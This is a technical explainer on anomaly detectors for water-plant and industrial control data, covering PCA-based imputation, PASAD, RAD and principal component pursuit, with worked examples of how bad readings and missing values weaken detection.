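Linear interpolation removes the jump by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap. It erases any pump cycle inside the gap, and it can show a valve as 40% open when that valve can only be open or closed. Curved interpolation, such as a cubic spline, can also overshoot to levels that a tank never reached. In live use, interpolation can't fill a gap until the next reading arrives.

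### Fitting PCA to the observed cells

Because the sensors are related, the other readings in a row are often the best guide to a missing one. Iterative PCA uses those readings to estimate the missing value. It first fills each gap with its column's mean, then fits PCA, projects every row onto the principal subspace, and replaces the filled cells with their projected values. It repeats the fitting, projection and replacement until the filled cells stop changing. The squared error over the observed cells never increases from one round to the next, so the method amounts to fitting PCA to those cells alone.

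Suppose a row has no level reading and a pressure two standard deviations above its mean. The first fill is 0, the mean in standardised units. Projecting (0, 2) onto the diagonal gives (1, 1), so the next fill is 1. Later rounds give 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A regression on the pressure would predict 1.96.

The filled cell lies exactly on the subspace, so it lacks the residual that real readings always have. If 36% of the rows in the two-sensor example have a filled cell, the root-mean-square residual comes out 20% too small, and an alarm threshold based on it will be too low. Statisticians address this with multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, runs the analysis on each completed table and combines the results. This takes more computing time.

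Iterative PCA is also as sensitive to outliers as ordinary PCA, and a tilted subspace then supplies the values for the gaps.

### MacroPCA

Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2018), in *MacroPCA*, combine the loop with protection against both cellwise and rowwise outliers. Their algorithm has several steps:

1. It predicts each cell from the columns that correlate with it, flags cells that are far from their predictions, and provides first values for the flagged and missing cells.
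2. It selects the least outlying rows, by default half of them.
3. It runs the iterative loop on those rows, updating the flagged cells as well as the missing ones.
4. It readmits rows that lie close to the resulting subspace and fits PCA again.
5. It estimates the centre and the directions within the subspace robustly, because good leverage points can still distort them.

The algorithm does not replace bad cells in rows it has flagged as outliers, because the replacements would make those rows look normal and the later steps would miss them.

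Simulations compared PCA methods on tables with 100 rows and 200 columns. With 20% of the cells missing and no outliers, ordinary iterative PCA was the most accurate, and MacroPCA was only slightly worse. With 20% missing and another 20% replaced by outliers, so that practically every row contained outliers, iterative PCA and a version that resists only rowwise outliers both failed. MacroPCA's error stayed low unless the outliers were close to the normal values. MacroPCA also performed well with 20% missing, 10% cellwise outliers and 10% rowwise outliers.

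In an astronomical catalogue of 20,000 stars, half the cells were missing and 84.6% of the rows had at least one gap, so deleting incomplete rows would have left about 3,000 stars. MacroPCA used all 20,000 and picked out a group that appeared to be giant stars, which iterative PCA did not reveal. None of these tests used data from a running plant. MacroPCA assumes that values are missing at random, which Fan's account of industrial gaps contradicts, and it ignores the order of the rows in time. It may still be useful for detectors that work on windows, where one bad reading recurs in many rows. *Multivariate Singular Spectrum Analysis by Robust Diagonalwise Low-Rank Approximation* (Centofanti, Hubert and colleagues, 2023) suggests it for that case.

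### How an imputer can hide an anomaly

A learned imputer, such as a neural network, trained only on normal data learns which value normally goes with the readings it has. If an attacker falsifies the tank level and the pressure reading is missing, the imputer fills in the pressure that would normally go with the false level, which removes the contradiction that would have exposed the attack. With iterative PCA, the residual in the two-sensor example is exactly zero whatever the level reading. This bias toward normal values does less harm in the training data, where the values are supposed to be normal, although it makes normal operation look more regular than it is.

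In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in The Presence of Missing Values*, Xiao and Fan (2024) tested how filling in missing values affects anomaly detection in tables without a time order. They trained imputers and detectors on normal rows only, with 20% or 50% of the cells missing. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal row, where 50% is chance. On heart-disease data with 20% missing, the neural detector NeuTraL AD scored 79% with mean filling. It scored 47% with MissForest, an imputer based on decision trees, and 38% with GAIN, a neural imputer. On network-intrusion data, the detector Isolation Forest scored 75% with mean filling and 95% with MissForest. Learned imputation can therefore hide anomalies, but it can also recover a lot of lost accuracy.

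Xiao and Fan's method, ImAD, trains the imputer and the detector together, using artificial anomalies that it generates. It scored 82% on the heart data and 97% on the intrusion data. The artificial anomalies must also contain gaps. On census data with values missing at random, ImAD scored 75% when the simulated gaps followed the same mechanism and 66% when they were completely at random.

Park and colleagues studied how blocks of missing values at detection time affect a detector trained on complete server data. In one test, 40% of each window was missing. With the gaps left at zero, the mean of the standardised data, the detector caught 34% of the anomalous points that were missing from a quarter to half of the windows containing them. Filling the gaps with an imputer called CSDI raised this to 74%, but also raised false alarms from 2.7% to 5.6% of normal points. With another imputer, TIMBA,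 the detector did worse than with no imputation, and its precision was 0.33. Park and colleagues attributed this to abrupt edges where the filled blocks met real readings.

Their own imputer is trained using the detector's score, so that filling a gap leaves normal windows unchanged and keeps artificial anomalies visible. With it, the detector caught 78% of the same points with 3.7% false alarms. The benefit depended on having related sensors. F1 rose by 0.36 with all 38 channels and by 0.04 with one. On two spacecraft datasets made up mostly of on/off commands, the imputer made detection slightly worse. A water plant has related levels, flows and pressures, but also many valves and pumps with only a few states.

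### Experiments on SWaT and WADI

Zheng, Koh and colleagues ran the most relevant test for water plants in *Graph Spatiotemporal Process for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection with Missing Values* (2024). They reduced both datasets to one reading every ten seconds and randomly deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the readings in the training and test data. They then filled the gaps in three ways and trained three existing detectors on the filled data.

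They compared these with their own GST-Pro, a neural network that forecasts each sensor from its recent past and from the other sensors. GST-Pro interpolates its inputs, but its training error counts only the observed cells. Its anomaly score depends on how unusual the forecasts are, so it doesn't need the current reading.

The table compares GST-Pro on SWaT with two of the existing detectors, both neural networks that reconstruct their input. Scores are PRC-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over five runs. A random detector would score about 12, because about 12% of the rows are attacks.

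| Detector | Gap filling | 10% missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-VAE | Last value | 68.6 | 67.7 | 58.9 |
| LSTM-VAE | Mean | 69.1 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| LSTM-VAE | Cubic spline | 68.9 | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| OmniAnomaly | Last value | 73.1 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| OmniAnomaly | Mean | 67.4 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| OmniAnomaly | Cubic spline | 69.6 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| GST-Pro | Spline inputs, observed cells in training | 73.3 | 69.0 | 67.0 |

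No filling method was best in every case. Spline filling gave LSTM-VAE its best result at 50% missing but made OmniAnomaly's performance collapse. The collapse was consistent across runs, whereas OmniAnomaly's scores with last-value filling varied by more than 20 points from run to run. On WADI, the existing detectors were mostly close to chance even at 10% missing, with ROC-AUC scores between 47 and 56. GST-Pro scored 73.9 on the same dataset at 10% missing and 72.6 at 50%.

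The losses in most rows of the table are probably small partly because of how the gaps were made. When half the readings disappear independently, the average gap lasts 20 seconds and fewer than 2% of gaps last longer than a minute. A slowly filling tank changes little in that time. Other sensors also usually remain available during a gap. A broken link that blanks a whole group of instruments for an hour would be a much harder test.

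Another option is to leave the gaps empty and score each row on its observed sensors. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, compared five ways of handling gaps in new observations. Ignoring the missing sensors worked surprisingly well for a detector that estimates probability densities, and they recommend it for that detector. They recommend different methods for two others, neither of them mean filling. PCA seems to benefit less from ignoring missing sensors. Zheng and colleagues replaced GST-Pro's scoring with a PCA version that averages the residual over the observed sensors only. With half the readings missing, the PCA version's PRC-AUC on SWaT fell from 59.7 to 44.4, while that of the original scoring fell from 73.3 to 67.0.

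## PASAD: the singular value decomposition of one sensor's history

PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy Attack Detector) compares a single sensor's recent readings with that sensor's history, so it cannot check a tank's level against the pressure at its floor. Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren designed it in *Truth Will Out* (2018) to catch attackers who try to hide their manipulation within the noise of the process. PASAD applies the singular value decomposition to overlapping stretches of the history, so a single bad reading enters the calculation hundreds of times.

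### From readings to an alarm

PASAD learns from N consecutive readings of normal operation, in these steps:

1. Choose a window length L and cut the record into overlapping windows, each starting one reading after the last. This gives K = N − L + 1 windows.
2. Write the windows side by side as the columns of a table with L rows. This table is the trajectory matrix X.
3. Compute the SVD of X and keep the R left singular vectors with the largest singular values, as the columns of a matrix U.
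4. Average the windows to get c, and project the average to get the centroid c̃ = Uᵀc.
5. For each new reading, form the window x of the latest L readings and compute the departure score D = ‖c̃ − Uᵀx‖², the squared distance from the centroid after projection.
6. Raise an alarm when D exceeds the largest score found in normal data.

The columns of U are the patterns of length L that account for most of the record. A constant level takes one pattern. A sine wave takes two, because any shifted copy of the wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine. A pump cycle with sharp corners takes several more.

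The distance in step 5 is the same whether the program computes it from the R numbers in Uᵀx or the L numbers in the full projection UUᵀx. Aoudi and colleagues call this the isometry trick. With L = 500 and R = 10, scoring a new reading takes about 5,000 multiplications, few enough for a very cheap computer.

Unlike ordinary PCA, PASAD does not subtract the mean before step 3. Most sensors read well above zero, so the constant pattern usually dominates. Raj (2022), in *[Re] Process Aware Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, found the first eigenvalue so much larger than the rest that he set R = 1. One of PASAD's designers told him that this gap is inherent in trajectory matrices. The tank in the earlier examples has a mean of 650 mm and a standard deviation of 80 mm, so the constant pattern's eigenvalue would be about 130 times that of either of the two patterns needed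 for a sine-shaped cycle.

With R = 1, PASAD is close to a moving average with an alarm limit. Every entry in the single column of U is about 1/√L, so the score is about L(m − m₀)², where m is the average of the last L readings and m₀ is the average over the training record.

### What the projection does to noise

Aoudi and colleagues say that PASAD makes it significantly harder for attackers to hide within the noise level. In *Departure-Based Intrusion Detection*, Aoudi (2019) attributes this to PASAD's "impressive noise-reduction capabilities". A steady sensor, such as a pressure gauge on a line held at its set point, shows how the noise reduction works.

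If the gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a window of 500 readings has an average squared length of 500, spread evenly over 500 perpendicular directions. The projection keeps ten of these directions, so normal scores average about 10.

If an attacker shifts the pressure by half a standard deviation, no single reading looks unusual. But once the shift fills the window, its squared length is 500 × 0.5² = 125, and it lies entirely along the constant pattern, which PASAD keeps. The score rises to about 135. In a clean record of 20,000 readings, the largest normal score would probably be no more than 40, so PASAD raises an alarm, but only a few hundred readings after the attack starts.

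This supports the claim for ordinary noise, whose small, independent errors average out, but not for rare large errors, because the threshold depends on the largest score in the record rather than the average.

### Seventy-five days in a paper factory

Few detectors in this field have run in a working plant. *The Nuts and Bolts of Deploying Process-Level IDS in Industrial Control Systems* (Almgren, Aoudi and colleagues, 2018) describes a 75-day run of PASAD in a Swedish paper factory on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. PASAD monitored the water content of the paper surface at the end of the production line. The measuring frame alone exposed more than 1,300 data registers, and the team chose one with help from a contact at the factory. PASAD needed about 160 KB of memory.

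The team trained PASAD on eight days of readings, which turned out to be too short to cover a full period of the signal. They then ran it for 15 days of normal operation and set the threshold slightly above the largest score from those 15 days. PASAD raised no false alarms during the rest of the trial. The factory sent no data for about 18 hours while it was down for maintenance, and the scores showed nothing unusual when readings resumed.

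The trial shows that PASAD is stable and takes little computation to run. It does not show how well PASAD detects attacks, because none occurred and the team did not set out to test detection. A threshold that a faulty reading had pushed far too high would also have produced no false alarms. The trial tested missing data only during monitoring, when the interruptions occurred, and the team added no errors to the training data.

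Other researchers have reproduced the original results on simulated data. Raj rewrote PASAD in Python and detected the same five attacks on the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, three stealthy and two meant to cause direct damage. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *IPAL*, started from a Python version, and their scores matched the original Matlab code's exactly. In the example they show, both versions detected the attack after about 3.58 hours.

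Outsiders can't repeat all of the original experiments. The GitHub repository, mikeliturbe's *PASAD*, contains the Tennessee Eastman data but not the SWaT data, whose owners don't allow redistribution, or the readings from a real water-distribution plant, which are confidential.

The reproductions and later studies use slightly different thresholds. Raj uses the score of the training window farthest from the centroid, while Maurya and colleagues also count the scores from a further stretch of normal data. (Their variant, EPASAD, keeps the SVD but replaces the spherical alarm boundary with an ellipsoid.) *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) sets the threshold slightly above the largest score in attack-free simulation runs and notes that this guarantees zero false alarms, though the guarantee covers only those runs.

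A threshold set at the maximum score from a short clean record can also be too low. The documentation of an R package, *An Implementation of Process-Aware Stealthy Attack Detection(PASAD)*, describes the trained threshold as "rather small" and offers a multiplier to raise it.

### One reading in many windows

Suppose a tank's level reads 600, 605, 610, 9,999, 620 and 625 mm, where 9,999 is an error code. With L = 3, the trajectory matrix is:

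| Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 605 | 610 | 9,999 |
| 605 | 610 | 9,999 | 620 |
| 610 | 9,999 | 620 | 625 |

The error code fills an antidiagonal and appears in three of the four windows. In a long record, a bad reading appears in L windows unless it is near the start or end.

A few bad readings can therefore affect many windows. A record of 20,000 readings with L = 500 has 19,501 windows. If 20 of the readings (0.1%) are spikes at least 500 readings apart and away from the ends, they affect 20 × 500 = 10,000 windows, or about 51%. Spikes at random positions would overlap more and affect about 39%. Forty spikes spaced exactly 500 readings apart could leave no clean window.

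One bad reading affects a fraction L/N of the windows, averaged over all its possible positions. Raj describes L as typically close to N/2, which makes this average about half. Centofanti and colleagues point out that a few outliers can therefore defeat robust PCA methods that classify whole windows as good or bad, because these methods need most windows to be clean.

However, the spikes still fill only 0.1% of the matrix's cells. Ordinary SVD does not classify windows, so the number of affected windows poorly predicts how far the spikes move its subspace.

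### How far one spike moves the subspace

Let S be the trajectory matrix of the clean readings. Let E be a matrix of the same size, with a 1 in each cell that holds the spike and 0 everywhere else. If the spike adds A to one reading, then X = S + AE. The vectors in U are the leading eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the lagged covariance matrix, which becomes:

XXᵀ = SSᵀ + A(SEᵀ + ESᵀ) + A²EEᵀ

If the spike is far enough from both ends, every row of E contains exactly one 1, and no two 1s share a column. EEᵀ is therefore the identity matrix, so the last term is A² times the identity. This term adds the same amount to the strength of every direction, so it changes neither the directions nor their order.

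In ordinary PCA, the whole squared term falls along one direction, which is how a single reading flipped the component in the two-sensor example. PASAD spreads the squared term evenly over all L directions, so only the cross term rotates the subspace, and the cross term grows with A rather than A².

The cross term is small in a long record. If the spike is at time t, the cross term's entry in row i and column j is A times the sum of the clean readings i − j steps before and after t. The matching entry of SSᵀ is a sum over all K windows. For a signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cross term's entry is about 2A/K times the SSᵀ entry, which is 1% for A = 100 and K = 19,501.

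For a pure sine wave, the cross term lies within the wave's own two directions, so it makes them stronger or weaker but doesn't rotate the subspace. A sine with a standard deviation of 1 has a strength of LK/2 in each direction, and the spike changes this by A × L × s, where s is the clean reading at the moment of the spike. If s is −1, the wave's strength falls to zero when A reaches K/2, or about 9,750 standard deviations. The 9,999 code in the tank example is 117 standard deviations from the mean, so it would change the wave's strength by only 1 or 2%.

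A large enough spike still ruins the subspace. As A grows without limit, the order of the directions depends only on the cross term, and thus on the 999 readings centred on the spike. So in the strict sense, a single reading can break PASAD, just as it can break the mean.

Shorter records offer much less protection. With 1,000 readings and L = 500, there are only 501 windows, and the spike needed to cancel the sine wave is about 250 standard deviations instead of 9,750. Most spikes are also too close to an end of the record for EEᵀ to be the full identity matrix. The A² term then strengthens only some positions in the window, which tilts the directions as in ordinary PCA.

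*A Robust Probabilistic Approach to Stochastic Subspace Identification* (2023) makes the same point about a related method, which infers a structure's vibrations from the covariances between sensor readings. Outliers have no visible effect on the result if they leave the covariances unchanged. The test data had three channels of 8,192 readings each, and 0.1% of all readings, about 24, were outliers. Larger shares of outliers degraded the results of both the standard method and a robust version.

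### What one spike does to the threshold

A spike has a much larger effect on the threshold. When it is at position l in a window, it adds A²‖u_l‖² to the window's score on average, where u_l is row l of U. The columns of U have length one, so the squared lengths of all L rows add up to R. Averaged over the L positions, the spike therefore adds A²R/L, and its largest addition is at least that much.

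For the steady pressure gauge, with L = 500, R = 10 and a spike of A = 100 noise standard deviations, this comes to 10,000 × 10/500 = 200. The threshold is then at least about 200, while normal scores still average about 10. The attack that shifted the pressure by half a standard deviation scores 135, so it no longer raises an alarm. An attacker can hold the pressure about 0.6 standard deviations from its normal value indefinitely, compared with about 0.25 without the spike.

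On a steady signal, R makes little difference to this comparison because normal scores average R and the spike adds A²R/L, a ratio of A²/L. A spike begins to matter when it exceeds roughly √L noise standard deviations, which is 22 for L = 500. On a signal that swings, the same spike does less harm because normal windows already lie far from the centroid. Windows of a sine wave with a standard deviation of 1 score about 500, and a spike of 100 adds about 200.

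Replacing the maximum with a high percentile would protect most detectors from a single bad reading, but not PASAD, because one spike inflates the scores of 500 of the 19,501 windows (2.6%). The 99th percentile would still be one of the inflated scores. The 95th would withstand one spike but not two well-separated ones.

*Process-Aware Defenses for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Aoudi, 2021), a later work by one of PASAD's designers, identifies the threshold as a key parameter of detectors like PASAD and includes a separate framework for choosing it.

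### Regular spikes and long faults

Spikes L or more readings apart never appear in the same window, so they don't reinforce one another in the covariance matrix XXᵀ. Two spikes closer than that appear together in some windows, which adds A² to the entries of XXᵀ that link positions separated by the distance between the spikes. If the spikes recur at a fixed interval shorter than L, these additions fall on the same entries and accumulate. A data logger that writes an error code each time it reconnects on a timer could produce this pattern.

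Suppose a sensor follows a sine wave with a standard deviation of 1, and every 25th reading has a spike of 20 standard deviations. Each window of 500 readings then contains 20 spikes, with a total squared length of 20 × 20² = 8,000. The spikes can fall in only 25 arrangements, depending on where the window starts. No two arrangements share a position, so they form 25 perpendicular directions. Each arrangement occurs in one window out of 25, so the spikes' squared length along each direction averages 8,000/25 = 320 per window.

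The sine wave has a strength of only 250 in each of its two directions, so all 25 spike directions rank above it. If PASAD keeps ten directions and uses one for the sensor's average level, the other nine will all describe spikes and none will describe the sine wave.

An attack that doubled the size of the wave would raise the score from about 500 to about 2,000 under a clean model, but would barely change it under the corrupted model. The corrupted model's threshold would also be at least 2,880, because the average training window scores 320 in each of the nine spike directions.

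The spikes damage the subspace here because they occur at regular intervals. The same number of spikes scattered at random would add only about 15 to the strength of most directions, too little to displace the wave. Only the constant pattern would gain more, because the spikes raise the average reading.

Consecutive bad readings are also worse than isolated ones, because their errors add up along the smooth patterns that PASAD tends to keep. Along the constant pattern, a run of b readings, each off by A, adds (bA)²/L to the score. With L = 500, one reading off by 100 adds 20, and ten in a row add 2,000. A fault that lasts for a whole window, about eight minutes at one reading per second, adds L × A², so a bias of five noise standard deviations adds 12,500.

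### Is PASAD non-robust?

Dutta, Mukhoty and Shukla (2020) argue in *Unsupervised Learning Based Robust Multivariate Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical Systems* that PASAD is not robust to bad training data, because the SVD is sensitive to outliers and a single outlier can corrupt the mean from which PASAD measures distance. Their detector, RAD, replaces both the SVD and the mean.

Both statements are true of the worst case, but isolated spikes in a long record have little practical effect. One spike shifts every entry of the average window by A/K, which is 0.005 noise standard deviations for A = 100 and K = 19,501, and adds about 0.01 to a normal score of 10. Twenty such spikes in the same direction shift the average by 0.1 and add about 5 to the score, which is noticeable but far less than the 200 that one spike adds to the threshold.

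The criticism is much stronger for short records, dense outliers and regular spikes. Centofanti and colleagues simulated four related series of only 70 readings each and shifted 10% or 20% of the values by up to eight noise standard deviations. Classical SVD was the most accurate method on the clean data, but its error kept growing as the outliers moved further out. Dutta and colleagues tested their own claim by corrupting two Tennessee Eastman variables every 25 time steps, a regular pattern that can displace a signal from PASAD's subspace, so their results are little evidence about the effect of occasional error codes.

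Dutta and colleagues also object that PASAD needs a separate model for each sensor. Aoudi and Almgren (2020), in *A Scalable Specification-Agnostic Multi-Sensor Anomaly Detection System for IIoT Environments*, remove that limitation with M-PASAD, which adds the sensors' lagged covariance matrices together. They acknowledge that it assumes attack-free training data. M-PASAD first divides each sensor's readings by their training standard deviation, which gives it a weakness that PASAD does not have. The ten error codes that raised the tank level's standard deviation from 80 to 306 mm would make the level's normal movements count for about 15 times less in the shared matrix.

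The criticism does not cover the threshold, the part of PASAD that a single spike damages most. A better subspace would not repair the threshold, because the average addition of A²R/L is the same for any R perpendicular directions, including those a clean record would give. To lower the threshold, a program would also have to remove the spike from the windows before scoring them.

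## RAD: separating sparse corruption and measuring from a median

Unlike PASAD, RAD (Robust Anomaly Detection) removes suspected errors from its training data before setting its alarm threshold. Dutta and colleagues argue that nobody can be sure a running plant is behaving normally, so a detector should tolerate faults, and even attacks, in the data it learns from. They described RAD in 2020 and renamed it *CatchAll* in the published version (Dutta, Mukhoty and Shukla, 2021). RAD compares all the sensors at one time step, whereas PASAD follows one sensor through time. RAD finds its subspace with a robust form of PCA and measures distance from a geometric median instead of a mean.

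### Splitting the record into two tables

The robust form of PCA is principal component pursuit (PCP), which *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) introduced to recover a table whose cells contain gross errors. Let M be the training record, with one row per time step and one column per sensor. PCP splits M into two tables of the same size, M = L + S. L has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. S is sparse, meaning that most of its cells are zero, and it should contain the errors.

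Searching directly for the L of lowest rank and the S with the fewest non-zero cells would take far too long. PCP solves an easier problem instead:

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L and stands in for the rank. The l1 norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the cells of S and stands in for the number of errors. The weight λ sets how heavily the values in S are penalized. The usual choice is λ = 1/√n, where n is the larger dimension of the table. Candès and colleagues proved that this value works for every table that meets their conditions, though they suggest adjusting it slightly in practice.

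For a plant record with 10,000 rows and 50 sensors, λ is 0.01. An error code 9,349 mm above the mean tank level would need its own pattern in L and would add roughly 9,349 to the nuclear norm. In S it would add only 0.01 × 9,349, or about 93, to the objective, so PCP moves it to S.

The same comparison works for errors that cover more sensors or rows. Suppose an error has size b in k sensors and lasts for a fraction f of the n rows. If it looks nothing like the patterns already in L, its penalty is about b√(kfn) in L and bkfn/√n in S, so the penalty in S is √(kf) times the penalty in L. This ratio is 0.01 for the single error code. It is about 7 for a pattern that all 50 sensors share throughout the record, so normal behaviour stays in L. The ratio is only a guide, because PCP can divide an error between the two tables.

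### The algorithm

PCP alternates between the two tables. It also keeps a third table Y, which accumulates the mismatch between M and L + S, and a positive number β, which sets the step size. S and Y start at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Compute the SVD of M − S + Y/β, subtract 1/β from every singular value, replace any negative result with zero and multiply the factors back together. The result is the new L.
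2. Take M − L + Y/β and move every cell towards zero by λ/β, setting it to zero if it would cross. The result is the new S.
3. Add β(M − L − S) to Y.

If λ/β is 5, step 2 turns cells of 3, −8 and 40 into 0, −3 and 35. Step 1 shrinks the singular values in the same way, which removes weak patterns and lowers the rank. (The 2009 preprint gives the two thresholds as β and λβ, but minimising its formula gives 1/β and λ/β.) The algorithm, an augmented Lagrangian method, stops when the mismatch M − L − S is tiny compared with M.

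### When the split is exact

Some tables have no unique split. A table with a single non-zero cell is both sparse and low-rank, so there is no way to tell whether that cell is a pattern or an error. Candès and colleagues therefore assume that the patterns in L are spread over many rows and columns. They measure the spread with an incoherence parameter, written κ here, which is close to 1 when the patterns are evenly spread and large when a few rows or columns dominate.

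The positions of the errors must not form a pattern either. If errors fill a whole column, they could exactly cancel the true readings, and no method could recover that column. To rule this out, Candès and colleagues assume that the bad cells lie at random positions.

Under these assumptions, PCP recovers L and S exactly from an n by n table, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰, as long as

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ n / (κ (log n)²) and the number of bad cells is at most ρₛ n²

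where c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are fixed constants. The errors can be any size. The theorem covers a fixed share of bad cells, however large the table, and those cells can touch every row. This suits scattered sensor errors, which defeat methods that accept or reject whole rows.

Candès and colleagues tested PCP on random square tables with 500 to 3,000 rows. When they corrupted 5% or 10% of the cells, PCP recovered L with a relative error below 0.00001 in every case and needed only 15 to 17 SVDs.

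PCP can also handle missing values if L + S has to match M only in the observed cells. In another experiment, Candès and colleagues gave an algorithm the locations of the unusable cells, and it recovered L over a much wider range of ranks and error rates than PCP did without that information. A historian's quality flags could provide the same information, though the makers of SWaT discarded theirs.

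### A median in many dimensions

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single sensor, it is the ordinary median. Its breakdown point is one half, like the ordinary median's.

Suppose four normal readings of two sensors are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and a fifth, faulty reading is (100, 100). The mean is (20.8, 20.8), far from every normal reading. The geometric median is (1.58, 1.58), inside the square formed by the normal readings. If the faulty reading moves to (10,000, 10,000), the mean moves to about (2,001, 2,001), but the geometric median does not move. Each point pulls on the geometric median with the same force, whatever its distance, so only the direction of the faulty reading matters.

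The geometric median has no direct formula, so it is approximated with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, weights every point by one over its distance from the guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess. In this example, starting from the mean gives 6.84, 2.60 and 1.74 for both coordinates in the first three rounds, and later rounds approach 1.58. The basic algorithm can stall if a guess lands exactly on a data point, but some versions avoid this.

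Outliers can still shift the geometric median, but only by a limited amount. Suppose 12% of the rows lie far away in one direction, while the rest are spread evenly in all directions around their centre in an 18-dimensional subspace. The geometric median then shifts by about 14% of a normal row's typical distance from the centre. The mean would shift by 12% of the outliers' distance, so its shift grows without limit as the outliers move farther away.

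### From the split to an alarm

RAD combines the two methods as follows:

1. Run PCP on the training table M to obtain L.
2. Find r perpendicular directions that span the rows of L, where r is the rank of L, and store them as the columns of a matrix A.
3. Project every original training row xᵢ onto this subspace, giving zᵢ = AAᵀxᵢ.
4. Compute the geometric median m of the projected rows with Weiszfeld's algorithm.
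5. Set the threshold θ to the largest distance between m and any row of L.
6. For each new row x, compute the score ‖m − AAᵀx‖ and raise an alarm if it exceeds θ.

Step 5 uses the rows of L, which no longer contain the errors that PCP moved to S. An isolated error code therefore cannot raise RAD's threshold, whereas it can make PASAD's many times larger.

The trained detector also needs very little memory. For a power testbed with 31 variables and r = 9, Dutta and colleagues count 351 stored numbers, or 1,404 bytes at four bytes each. They note that one programmable logic controller stores a number in two bytes, which halves the total to 702 bytes, and that RAD could run on the controller itself if it supports matrix multiplication. PASAD with 500-reading windows and ten directions would need 20,000 bytes per sensor for its directions alone, or 620,000 bytes for 31 sensors. Dutta and colleagues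 describe RAD's memory and time as proportional to the number of sensors d, treating r as a constant. Both grow with d × r, but the difference hardly matters for systems of this size.

### Three datasets and five attacks

Dutta and colleagues ran PCP on three records that contained attacks or other anomalies, without giving it the labels.

| Record | Rows | Variables | Abnormal rows | Rank of L |
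|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 449,919 | 51 | 12% | 18 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 4,801 | 41 | 17% | 24 |
| Power distribution testbed | 12,310 | 31 | 1.5% | 9 |

The SWaT row count matches the attack file alone, so RAD apparently did not use the seven days of normal data. PCP took 5,970 iterations on the attack file. Candès and colleagues found that PCP also needed more iterations on real video (806 for one airport clip) than on random tables, and suggested that real data fit the low-rank and sparse model less well.

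They then plotted the scores of RAD and PASAD during five attacks:

- In SWaT, an attacker holds the inlet valve MV-101 open and overfills the first tank past its permitted 800 mm. RAD's score crosses the threshold at the start of the attack and drops back afterwards, while PASAD's stays below its threshold.
- In a second SWaT attack, the level sensor LIT-301 suddenly rises above 900 mm. RAD raises an alarm, and PASAD's score does not react.
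- In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the attacker pushes the variable XMEAS(14) well above its normal level. RAD detects the attack, and PASAD detects it late.
- A similar attack on XMEAS(6) raises an alarm in RAD and none in PASAD.
- In the power testbed, one sensor reading spikes. RAD's score rises until it touches the threshold, and PASAD's does not respond.

The robustness test added two kinds of corruption to the Tennessee Eastman training data, which already contained anomalies: Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 across the whole table, and bursts of corruption in XMEAS(6) and XMEAS(14) every 25 time steps. RAD still detected the attack on XMEAS(14), while PASAD's score fell below its threshold.

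RAD learned a usable model from records in which up to 17% of the rows were abnormal, which normal-only training does not attempt, but the evidence for its accuracy is thin. The 2020 paper gives no precision, recall, F1 or false-alarm rate. Its two SWaT plots cover only 2 of the 36 attacks, and both attacks took a tank past its permitted maximum, so an ordinary high-level alarm would have caught them. The abstract of *CatchAll* (2021) repeats the claim that the method outperforms existing techniques on several datasets, but gives no figures.

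### How fair the comparison was

PASAD's designers built it for training data without attacks, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments put such methods at a disadvantage. The result confirms that PASAD needs clean data, but it provides little evidence about whether RAD is better than other robust methods.

The two detectors also differ in at least four ways. RAD uses all sensors, scores single time steps, and relies on PCP and the geometric median, whereas PASAD uses one sensor, scores windows, and relies on the SVD and the mean. A comparison with ordinary PCA on the same rows, changing one component at a time, would have shown which of these differences mattered. The plots cannot show whether the geometric median contributed anything, since PCP had already removed some outliers from the subspace and the threshold.

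Dutta and colleagues also describe no separate test set, so the attacks they plotted appear to come from the training tables. A training row is xᵢ = Lᵢ + Sᵢ, and its projection is Lᵢ + AAᵀSᵢ because Lᵢ already lies in the subspace. By construction, Lᵢ is no farther from m than θ, so an alarm on a training row can come only from the part that PCP moved to S. If the attacks do come from the training tables, the plots show that PCP separated them out as errors with the whole record available, which is easier than detecting a new attack in live data.

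The same issue affects PASAD. If its training record had included the attack, its threshold would have been at least as high as the attack's largest score, and it could not have raised an alarm. But PASAD did detect the first Tennessee Eastman attack, though late, so its training data or threshold must have been different for that attack. Dutta and colleagues do not give the training period, window length or number of directions they used for PASAD.

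On clean Tennessee Eastman data, PASAD detects attacks, as Wolsing and colleagues confirmed, but it is only a moderate baseline. Maurya and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the RAD paper, measured its recall over all sensors at 50.3% for stealthy attacks, 46.2% for attacks meant to cause direct damage, and 7.5% for very small manipulations that they call micro-stealthy attacks. These figures are low partly because the labels mark an attack from its first moment, before its effects have reached most sensors.

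### What the distance does not measure

RAD's score leaves out the residual, the part of a reading that lies outside the subspace. For the tank's level and pressure, the physically impossible reading (0.8, 0.2) projects exactly onto the centre of the normal data. The median is also at the centre, so RAD gives this reading a score of zero, lower than the score of almost any normal reading.

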